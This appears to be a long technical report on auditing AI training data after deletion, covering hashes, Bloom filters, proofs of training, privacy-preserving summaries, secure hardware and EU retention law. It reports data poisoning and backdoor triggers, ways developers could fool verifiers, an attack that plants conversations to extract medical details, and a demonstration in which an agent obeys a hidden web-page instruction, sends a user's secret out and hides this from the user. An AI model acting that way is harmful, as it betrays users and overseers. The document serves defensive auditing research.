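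An outside auditor could prevent repeated draws by choosing the random numbers after the developer has fixed the list of records. If the developer knew the numbers earlier, it could arrange for particular records to be missed. The auditor would also need proof that the list was complete and that nobody changed it later, and hashes could provide part of that proof. In federated learning, the sampling would have to happen on users' phones.

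Vehicle recorders give outsiders somewhat more independence. The rules fix what triggers a recording and how the data is formatted, and manufacturers must make sure a tool for reading the recorder is on sale within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. Crash investigators with access to the car don't have to ask the manufacturer to select data for them. Tampering is still possible, and an engineers' group warned NHTSA that someone could delete or copy the data through a car's diagnostic port.

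### Whose records are kept

Sampling reduces how much data an operator keeps about each person more than it reduces the number of people whose data is kept. If a programmer's typing sends 1,000 requests to Tab in a day, a 1% sample will include about ten of them, and the chance that it includes none is less than one in 20,000. Nearly every regular user would be in the sample by the end of the day.

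Sampling whole users leaves out 99% of people, but the operator keeps everything the others typed. It could choose new people each month so that nobody stays in the sample for long. With strata for small groups, the people who benefit most from checks on how the model treats them also give up the most privacy. In the example with 5,000 requests in an uncommon language, keeping 1,000 gives each request a 20% chance of selection, about 20 times the usual rate.

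A reservoir also holds more records over time than remain in it at the end. By Vitter's formula, a reservoir of 250,000 drawn from 25 million requests will have held about 1.4 million of them at some point. The operator has to delete replaced records everywhere, including from backups, or the sample it actually keeps will be more than five times the stated size.

If people can have their records removed from the sample, the remaining records may no longer represent the stream. For example, people with medical or legal questions might be more likely to request removal. The operator can limit the bias by counting the removals in each stratum, without keeping the contents of the removed records.

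Vehicle rules protect drivers partly by limiting what the recorder saves. The American rules leave audio and video out of the event data, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) also excludes the driver's details, the location, and the date and time of the crash. American owners' manuals must explain that the recorder doesn't save names, but police could combine its data with personal details from a crash investigation. Limiting what is saved works less well for conversations, because people write their names, illnesses and employers into the text, and removing those details could also remove what an investigator needs.

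## What can hashes and other compact records prove?

An operator that deletes its training data can keep a short fingerprint of every record. Someone who still has a copy of a record can then check whether it was in the training data, and the operator can't quietly change its account of the data later.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but a small change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No publicly known method can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or recover an input from its hash except by guessing.

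An operator commits to a record by publishing its hash. This fixes the content now, and the operator can reveal it later. A plain hash does not always hide the content. If the record is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) therefore describes commitments that hash the record together with a random number. The operator later reveals both to prove what it committed to.

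A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. For four records, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together to get h(AB) and the other two to get h(CD). The operator then hashes h(AB) and h(CD) together to get the root, and publishes it. To prove that C was in the tree, someone needs C, the hash of D, and h(AB). The checker hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the outcome with the published root. If anyone has altered a letter of C, the roots differ.

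With four records, each proof needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. For 100 million records a day, a proof takes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. The hashes of all the records take up 3.2 GB a day, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. Storing a year's hashes would cost around $12 a month at the $10 per terabyte assumed earlier. The operator could delete these hashes if it first sent each user the 27 needed to prove that their record was in the tree. If each day's root also includes the previous day's, the operator can't rewrite one day's records without changing every later root.

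An operator can also commit to its list of records by publishing a root and a count before an outside auditor chooses a random sample. The operator then has to produce the chosen records, with their proofs, before it deletes the rest.

### What a hash log leaves out

Once a record and all its copies are gone, its hash is 32 random-looking bytes, and investigators can't tell from them whether the record was about cooking or malware. A hash log is useful only when someone else has a copy of a record, such as a user who saved a conversation or a child-protection organisation with a list of known images. LAION found abuse images in its dataset this way, using hashes it had stored more than a year earlier.

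The operator can also prove that a record was absent if it sorts the hashes before building the tree. It then shows that the two hashes on either side of where the missing one would have been are neighbours. This rules out only an exact copy in that tree, because even one extra space gives a record a different hash.

The bigger gap is that the operator decides what goes into the tree. It could leave out 250 poisoned records and train on them anyway, and every proof from the tree would still be valid. It could also log records that it never used. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that without an independent witness, an operator can fabricate a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place. They propose that an auditor install a device in the data centre to hash the traffic between machines, so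 that the operator's account has to match the recorded hashes. Their device can't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps.

### Searching for pieces of text

Hashes of whole records work poorly for finding a passage inside a longer text. If a user pasted a test question into a chatbot and added "please solve this", the hash of the message would not match the hash of the question. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) addresses this by recording short pieces of the training text in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether something belongs to a set.

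A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. To add an item, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program changes those positions to 1. Suppose "cat" sets positions 2 and 7, and "dog" sets positions 4 and 7. If "cow" corresponds to positions 2 and 5, it was definitely never added, since position 5 is still 0. But if "fox" corresponds to positions 2 and 4, the filter gives a false positive. The filter never misses an item that was added. For a false-positive rate q, a well-designed filter needs about

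1.44 × log₂(1/q)

bits per item, which is 14.4 bits for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Marone and Van Durme cut the Pile into non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters and stored them in a Bloom filter at about 14 bits each. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. Lowering its rate of false matches to 1 in 10,000 would take about 36 GB. To check a passage, their program looks up every run of 50 characters in it, because the original cuts could fall anywhere. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a whole stored piece, but a shorter one may not, so the program can miss it.

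A passage of 1,000 characters has 951 overlapping 50-character pieces, so about one of them will match by chance. The program therefore looks for matches exactly 50 characters apart and joins them into a chain. The probability of three chance matches in a row at given positions is one in a billion. When Marone and Van Durme checked newspaper articles published after the Pile was created, they found isolated matches but no chains. They also found that the Pile contained a full document from a 2020 test of translation between English and Inuktitut, a leak an auditor would want to know about.

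For a stream of 100 million records of 10 kilobytes each, such a filter would take up about 35 GB a day. The publisher of a test could use it to check for leaks long after the operator had deleted the conversations. The makers of StarCoder, a model that writes code, already use this kind of filter in a programming tool to highlight generated code that also appears in the training data.

But the filter doesn't record where a piece came from or how often it appeared, so it would miss the repetition in 250 nearly identical poisoned documents. A three-word trigger phrase would usually be too short to look up. If someone changed one character in every stored piece, nothing would match, even though the text would read almost the same. Paraphrases wouldn't match either, and they can still affect the model, as the experiments with animal preferences showed.

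### Guessing what the records said

Someone who holds a hash can't reverse it, but they can hash guesses at the original data and check for a match. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a chip that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds. A long conversation is too varied to guess as a whole, but a four-digit sensor reading has only 10,000 possible values. Hashes of data this easy to guess need nearly as much protection as the data itself, and the law may treat them as personal data.

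The pieces of text in a Bloom filter are easier to guess than whole conversations because they are shorter. If a filter held every overlapping piece, an attacker who knew one piece could drop its first character, try each possible next character, and read the document one character at a time. Marone and Van Durme avoid this by storing only pieces that don't overlap, so an attacker must guess the next 50 characters at once. That is hard for ordinary prose, but easier for a form letter in which only a six-digit patient number changes. The attacker would need a million guesses, and the filter's errors would make about 1,000 wrong numbers match along with the right one, which offers some protection.

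An operator can prevent guessing by adding a secret to each hash. It can use a different random number for each record, give that number to the user, and then delete its own copy. Or it can use a keyed hash, which uses the same secret key for every record. An outside auditor could hold the key and limit the number of lookups, so that neither the operator nor a thief could test millions of guesses. Destroying the key later would make the hashes unusable.

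To find edited copies, the operator needs a similarity hash, which changes little when the text does. One of these is MinHash, which developers, including those of GPT-3, have used to remove near-duplicates from training data. It treats a text as a set of short pieces, hashes them all and keeps the smallest value. For two texts with sets of pieces A and B, the probability of getting the same smallest value is

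|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both. If each text has 100 pieces and they share 80, the probability is 80/120, or 67%. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions should give about 67 matches. An investigator with one poisoned document could use this to find lightly edited versions of it in a deleted stream. A thorough paraphrase would still escape, since it shares few pieces with the original.

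| Type of fingerprint | Who can look up a record | Can an attacker guess records? | Does it find edited copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone with an exact copy | Yes, if there are few possibilities | No |
| Hash with a random number for each record | Someone with the copy and its number | Only with the number | No |
| Keyed hash | Someone with the copy and access to the key | Only with access to the key | No |
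| Similarity hash | Anyone with a similar text | Yes, and close guesses also match | Lightly edited ones |

The type of record in the last row protects privacy less well than an ordinary hash. An attacker who gets 40 matches out of 100 knows that a guess is partly right and can improve it step by step, which is impossible with an ordinary hash.

### Showing that the data produced the model

None of these fingerprints links the data to the weights. Proof-of-Learning, introduced in 2021, was meant to let a developer show that it had trained a model itself. The developer hands over a training transcript, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. Researchers soon found ways to fool the original scheme. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal called Proof-of-Training-Data. The verifier should be able to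 detect a false account of the data even if the developer uses more computing power on the deception than it used for training.

Their verifier receives the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. To check a segment, the verifier trains on the reported data from the checkpoint before it, then compares the result with the next reported checkpoint. The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the two runs moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by about 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. Rounding normally causes some error. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier needs tests that use less to choose which segments to repeat.

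One of these tests uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just trained on. For an example d and checkpoint w, Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M(d, w) = (average loss on held-out examples) − L(w; d)

where the held-out examples are data that the model did not train on. Suppose that at one checkpoint the loss is 3.2 both for d and for the held-out examples. At the next, it is 3.0 for d and 3.1 for the others. M has risen from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the model trained on d in between. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which had up to 1 billion weights, average memorisation was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the examples, and then faded. If a developer makes up checkpoints instead of training, this pattern is missing.

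The same measurement can put an upper bound on how much of the reported data the developer skipped. The verifier picks a threshold so that the rise in M is below it for 10% of the held-out examples. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold, while examples the model trained on rarely should. If 4% of a reported segment falls below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of that segment (4% divided by 10%).

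Choi and colleagues also make it harder to invent a false history to fit a finished model. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where H is the hash function and r is a number chosen by the developer. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces a single example, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. This blocks forgeries that swap one batch for another with almost the same gradient. The verifier can check the seed from the hashes alone, so this part still works after the data are gone.

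Running the new tests on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier retrains. But the memorisation test can't detect examples that the developer left out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. In one experiment, the developer secretly added 5% of extra data to one of 18 segments. The verifier could see an unusually large change in that segment's weights and confirm it by retraining. The added data was about 0.28% of the whole run, over 1,700 times the share of poisoned text that was enough to backdoor the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't detect backdoors or small amounts of copyrighted text.

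Verifiers have to retrain segments within the retention window or use copies held by others, but the memorisation test needs less data. An operator that kept its checkpoints, a random 1% of the stream and some held-out records could make that test possible years later. A single user's saved conversation would be weaker evidence, because measurements for individual examples vary a lot.

The method can be extended to large batches that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each. But Choi and colleagues say it does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, where the developer doesn't know the data in advance. Cursor's live training is an example of such learning.

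### Checking updates before the data disappear

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the checking into the training run, while the data still exist. A program on the developer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights before each update, a hash of the batch, and a fingerprint of the weights afterwards. It then repeats randomly chosen updates and compares the results. The choice depends on a secret key and on the values already recorded, so the developer can't know in advance which updates the program will check. The program signs each log entry and links it to the previous one, and the log remains after the data are deleted.

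Hashing all the weights after every update would be slow, so the program first multiplies them by a fixed table to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights that leaves these numbers the same must affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by repeating updates. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and repeated about 1% of updates. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer with the system.

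If the program repeats a random 1% of updates, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 dishonest updates and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. In Liu and Sharma's tests, which spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, the system detected harmful amounts almost every time. But if an operator used all 250 poisoned documents in a single update, the program would have only a 1% chance of repeating that update. An operator whose run has few, large updates could repeat a larger share of them.

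The log can also answer whether a passage was in the training data. It stores a value for every overlapping window of L tokens, calculated as

F(r) = d(r)a^(L−1) + d(r+1)a^(L−2) + … + d(r+L−1) mod p

where d(r) is the number of the token at position r, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Anyone with a passage can calculate its values and look for them. This is convenient for public data but risky for private conversations, because neighbouring values satisfy

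F(r+1) − aF(r) = d(r+L) − a^L d(r) mod p

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only ten billion pairs on the right-hand side, and if p is much larger than that, usually only one pair fits. Someone who knows a and p and has the values in order could therefore recover the text. An operator would have to keep this part of the log secret or leave it out.

Outsiders also have to trust the program that writes the log. It runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy or change it because its code is deliberately hard to read. They mention a stronger but slower alternative, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Secure hardware is another possibility.

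### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a developer could prove that it computed an update correctly from a committed batch without showing the verifier the batch or the weights. The developer first writes the computation as a large set of equations. Many of these equations give the value of a long sum, because matrix multiplication consists of such sums.

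The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, and the developer says that its values at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9.

1. The developer adds up the values over y and sends the result, g(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 36. The developer sends f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
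3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and calculates 16 × 3 + 10 = 58. A single value of f now settles the matter, and f(5, 3) is indeed 58.

If the true total were not 9, the developer would have to send a false g in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a check at a number chosen randomly from an enormous range would almost certainly expose the false g. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 such rounds. In a real proof, the developer commits to the data beforehand and proves the final value from that commitment. Further techniques hide the intermediate values.

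These proofs still require the developer to have the data when it creates them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later choose a question about the data and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct. If the developer deletes the data after the training proof, it can no longer answer new questions this way. Before deleting a batch, it could prove that no record matched a list of known abuse images, and that proof would remain valid, but someone has to think of the question before the data is deleted.

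Proofs of training have reached larger models, but mostly for a small part of the training. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for deep learning, takes less than a second per update for 10 million weights, according to Liu and Sharma. Kaizen (2024) needs about 15 minutes per update for an image classifier called VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved updates to language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof covered one update of a LoRA adapter on a single example and took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to create the commitments. A verifier could check it in under four seconds.

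Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, say that proving an update takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At the speed of Liao and colleagues' slowest model, one chip could finish about 22 proofs in a five-hour Composer cycle, which uses billions of tokens and changes all of the model's trillion weights. Xia and colleagues also list *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), whose method takes 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four chips and can combine the proofs for a whole run into one certificate.

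Several researchers try to avoid proving every update. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is close to the best possible one for a committed dataset. This seems a poor fit for a model whose data change every few hours and that never settles at a best point. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves which dataset a language model is tied to, without verifying how the model was trained.

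Liang and colleagues' method doesn't use the training data. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An operator could commit to every checkpoint it releases, and an auditor could test one a year later, knowing that it was the original. A very good score on a text would suggest that the model had trained on it, though this would be as uncertain as other membership tests.

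Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for the largest models in June 2026, in which the developer would commit to intermediate results during training and prove only randomly chosen parts. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights and that a working prototype would take about three years. The developer would have to store the weights from recent updates, about 81 terabytes for 100 updates. The estimates cover initial training on a fixed dataset, and the design does not yet include reinforcement learning.

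## Can data be examined before deletion, or kept where no one can freely read them?

Auditors can use hashes and proofs to check a suspicion about deleted data, but not to look through the data and notice something unexpected. An operator could have the data searched before deleting it, or keep it sealed so that people can read it only under agreed conditions. Engineers working on federated learning needed such methods early because they can't read the text on users' phones, even while it exists.

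### Debugging with artificial examples

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, list six tasks for which engineers normally read raw data:

- checking that a random sample looks as it should
- studying examples that the model gets wrong
- studying examples with unknown labels, such as words outside a keyboard's vocabulary
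- studying users or categories for which the model works badly
- labelling examples by hand
- finding kinds of data that the model meets in use but rarely saw in training.

One proposal is for engineers to write each selection rule as a program that runs on phones, then train a second model on the examples it selects. This model generates artificial examples, which the engineers read instead of the real ones.

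The second model could repeat someone's private text, so they train it with differential privacy. In each round, every phone shrinks its update to length S if it is longer than that. The server averages the updates from n users and adds random noise to each weight, typically of size zS/n. One user can move the average by at most S/n, so with z = 1 the noise is about as large as the most one user can contribute. If 500 users push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect can be 500 times the noise.

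The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one user's data. For any set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

where M(D) is the model trained on D. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

In the first experiment, a keyboard model was trained to predict the next word in posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Augenstein and colleagues added a fault to the program that splits sentences into words, so that in 10% of sentences it joined the first two words. "I have", for example, became a single unknown word. The share of unknown words rose from 6.5% to 7.6%, from which an engineer could tell that something was wrong, but not what. Sentences generated by the keyboard model had more unknown words than usual at the start. The engineer could then find the cause with a second generator, trained only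 to spell unknown words. Its most likely word was "regex", a programming term, before the fault and "i have" after it, followed by "i am".

The privacy guarantee in this experiment was weak. Its ε was 9.22, so one person's posts could in principle make some result about 10,000 times more likely. The real leakage is often much smaller than this limit.

When the fault affected only 1% of sentences, no joined words appeared among the generator's top 20. The list's length may explain this better than noise does. If the frequency of "i have" fell roughly in proportion to the fault rate, it would have appeared about once per thousand generated words, compared with about 1.5 times per thousand for the twentieth word on the list. An engineer who read a longer list might have found it.

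The second experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, after a faulty update had swapped black and white on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users whose writing the app read well and another on users whose writing it read badly. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious. With only 3,400 users, ε was about 10 million, which gives no privacy protection. They calculated that an app with 2 million users could get images of the same quality with an ε between 1.48 and 2.38.

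They accept that a practical tool would have to detect faults in a small share of the data and work with little adjustment, since every extra training attempt weakens the overall privacy guarantee. Labelling by hand would also need more realistic examples. In the keyboard experiment, they assumed that engineers already had generators trained before the fault appeared, and they recommend training new ones continually. An operator that deletes its stream would have to do this, because it couldn't train a generator on last month's data.

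### Why rare records disappear

Differential privacy limits what investigators can learn about any one user, and it protects an attacker as well as it protects a patient describing an illness. Suppose that ε is 1 and that, without a certain user's data, a strange phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing anywhere in the artificial examples an investigator reads. With that user's data, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. If an attacker sent 250 poisoned documents from one account, the same limit would apply to all of them together, because the guarantee covers each user's data as a whole.

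Private counts have the same problem. One common way to publish a list of phrases is to add noise to each count and leave out any phrase whose noisy count falls below a threshold. If each user contributes one phrase and the noise follows a standard bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, the threshold is

1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With ε = 1 and δ at one in 100 million, this is about 18.7. A trigger phrase from five accounts would get onto the list less than once in a million attempts, but a phrase from 100 accounts would almost certainly appear.

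*Generating Higher-Fidelity Synthetic Datasets with Privacy Guarantees* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2020) uses a different definition of privacy, which gives less protection to unusual records. Its artificial images were clear enough to reveal a subtler fault, in which software had rotated handwritten digits. A classifier trained only on the artificial digits recognised 94.2% of real ones, compared with 99.2% for one trained on real digits. This is encouraging for labelling, but the improvement depends on weaker privacy for the people with the most unusual data.

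In October 2025, Google's main system for private statistics did not yet include private synthetic data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, list such data among the features Google hopes to add once the system can run larger models on secure graphics chips. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, name two methods, Urania and PrivCert, that summarize usage patterns with differential privacy, but they point out that investigators of rare failures or suspected abuse may need more context than such patterns provide.

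### Summaries written by a language model

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. A small language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then groups the lists using k-means, which starts with k centres and repeatedly assigns each list to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its group.

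Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and description. A final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and statistics about each group, but not the conversations.

Reviewers approved 96% of 200 summaries, and most errors were in long conversations where the summary left out some subjects. Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on about 19,500 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it was right 84% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so many operators could afford to process conversations this way before deleting them.

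Clio can find patterns that someone reading conversations one at a time would miss. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts and review flagged conversations. They couldn't review conversations that Anthropic had already deleted. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that something never happened.

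The operator has to choose its questions before deletion. If OpenAI had kept only a summary of what each ChatGPT user wanted, it could not have counted mentions of goblins later, because a summary like "help with a cover letter" doesn't record the words in the answer. An operator could keep the individual summaries and regroup them later, but could not recover details that the summarizing model left out. Attribution scores computed during training have the same limitation. Keeping individual summaries is also less private than keeping only group descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues found identifying information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

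An attacker can still get private information from the group descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio to make it reveal the medical histories of fictional patients. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they succeeded in up to 65% of cases, though less often when Clio processed more conversations. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, opened it to some outside researchers in August 2026 and reported that external auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider that these researchers, or people they know, could plant conversations.

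Google's system relies less on a language model to keep details private. In its Recorder app, a small model called Gemma reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic. Another program limits how much each upload can affect the topic totals, adds noise and releases only the results. Even if someone wrote a prompt to single out one person's transcript, the noise would protect it. The system discards much more than Clio does, since analysts get only the noisy totals and no written description of what people said. Cheu and colleagues give no figure for how often Gemma chose the right topic. The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, so people who upload often have weaker protection.

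### Computers that the operator can't look into

Google processes these transcripts on secure hardware so that its own staff can't read them. The chip encrypts the memory a program uses and signs a statement containing a hash of the software. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can compare the hash with that of the published code and confirm what the machine is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains how data move through such a system.

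1. Google publishes the code that will handle the data, and adds signed fingerprints of the programs and their permitted uses to a public log run by an independent non-profit.
2. A program called the ledger starts on secure hardware. It creates an encryption key for phones to use and keeps the matching decryption key in its own memory.
3. A phone checks the chip's signed statement, the public log and the list of permitted uses.
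4. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the list so that nobody can change it later, and uploads both.
5. When another program on secure hardware asks to read the data, the ledger checks the program's code and settings, and how often programs have already used the data. If the list allows the request, the ledger releases the key.
6. The program encrypts any intermediate results. Only the last program in the sequence can release a readable result, such as a total with noise added.
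7. When the key expires, the ledger deletes it, and nobody can decrypt the data or the intermediate results again.

The public log lists the programs allowed to access the data, and the ledger records actual use. Deleting an encryption key of a few dozen bytes is also much easier than finding and erasing every copy of a large archive.

Investigators could still ask some new questions before the key expires. The list of permitted uses must specify the noise and how many times programs may use each upload, but it doesn't have to specify the prompt that Gemma applies to each transcript. If the list allowed a second use, Google could write a new prompt after an incident and get a new set of totals, but it could not then decide to read an individual suspicious transcript.

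Users have to trust the chip's maker and assume that it isn't working with the operator. Eichner and colleagues do not try to defend against physical attacks on the chip or flaws in the processor. An operator may also learn something from the length of encrypted files, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) warns that such leaks, or bugs in the secure hardware, could expose private data even if everything else works. Someone also has to check that the published code protects privacy. The phone's software usually runs outside secure hardware, so users have to trust it to make the checks in step 3.

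Deletion also depends partly on the operator, because the ledger has no reliable clock of its own and uses the operator's. Google could slow the clock to keep old data readable, but phones would then treat new keys as already expired and upload nothing.

### Investigating inside the sealed machine

Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system for AI agents in which private data can be read during an investigation without being shown to the operator. Before any of a user's data can leave the secure hardware, the system must record exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

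In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The agent followed a hidden instruction on the café's web page and sent the secret to an outside address. It told the user only the opening hours. The user found the disclosure in the log and reported it without repeating the secret. An investigating agent then read the saved conversation inside the sealed machine, identified the malicious instruction and sent the company a report that left out the secret. The log also recorded that report.

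Recording every disclosure slowed agents by only 0.44% across 723 test tasks. All 13,402 of the agents' requests to outside tools matched a record in the log. But CORDE does not yet cover computations that combine several users' data, as training usually does. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a company would avoid hiding secrets in coded reports, because the reports would remain as evidence against it.

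### An archive that takes several keys to open

An operator could instead encrypt its stream and split the key among several parties. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The operator gives the point (1, 10) to a regulator and (2, 13) to a privacy organisation, keeps (3, 16), and erases the original key. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key where x is 0. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could have any value where x is 0. Real systems use enormous numbers, and an operator can require three parties by using a parabola instead of a line.

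The parties could agree to open the archive only after a serious incident, but mathematically any two of them could still open it for any reason, and a court might order them to. If two parties lose their shares, nobody can open it. Shiina and colleagues mention that the software behind CORDE's log can use key shares to recover from a crash, but they don't rely on this feature. If too many of their servers failed at once, users would lose access to the log.

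Once two parties have combined their shares, they can read and copy everything the key protects. The operator should use a different key for each day, so that an investigation into one week doesn't expose the whole year. The parties could also combine their shares only inside secure hardware that runs an agreed search and returns the matching records. At the storage price assumed earlier, keeping a year of requests to Cursor's Tab would cost about $14,600 a month.

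A sealed archive is not evidence of what the operator did before sealing it. The operator had readable records for training and could have secretly kept a copy. It could also have left embarrassing records out of the archive, although commitments published beforehand would reveal the removal of any record they covered. At least two parties have to destroy their shares to delete a day's data permanently, and no party can prove that it kept no copy.

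### Copies that users keep

The operator could also delete its own copy and rely on users to keep theirs. Some business customers already have a similar arrangement for monitoring misuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers' prompts and answers stay on computers that the customers control. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with the customer's key. Automated systems look for misuse across related conversations and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. The customer can investigate using its own records and decide whether to share them. OpenAI still keeps images for review if they may show child sexual abuse.

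Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree, so its system is not designed to explain what a model learned. But a customer that did agree could keep a copy of its data in the same way, with a proof that the copy matches the operator's published commitment. The customer alone would decide who could read the copy and when.

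Relying on records that users keep would work best for faults that affect many people. If 2% of users kept their records and agreed to share them, a fault that affected 10,000 users would leave investigators with about 200 people's records. These volunteers might not be typical of all users. An attacker who planted 250 poisoned documents would have a strong reason to destroy their copies. A bank may well still have its records a year later, but few people keep a log of what they typed on an old phone.

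Users would also take on the risks of storing the data. An employer or the police could demand a copy, and a thief could steal one. If the proof were stored with the data, the thief could show that an embarrassing conversation was real.

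## What does the law require developers to keep, and what must they delete?

The law limits which of these arrangements developers can choose. In Europe, the AI Act requires some developers to keep records for up to ten years, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Neither law specifies how long a developer must keep the data used to update a model. In the United States, courts can order a company to stop deleting data, and medical device makers must document each change to a device that learns.

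### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. A code editor like Cursor would not normally count as high-risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first five rows below follow the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last row applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

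| Duty | What the provider must do | Does it reach the data behind a later update? |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months | Not expressly |
| Data governance | Train on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for bias | Probably, but with no duty to keep them |
| Technical documentation | Describe the system and its training data, and keep the documents for ten years | Only as a description |
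| Feedback loops | Reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Yes, but it specifies no records |
| Planned changes | Describe future changes before the first assessment | Only through the plan |
| Public summary | Publish a summary of the training content | Only in outline |

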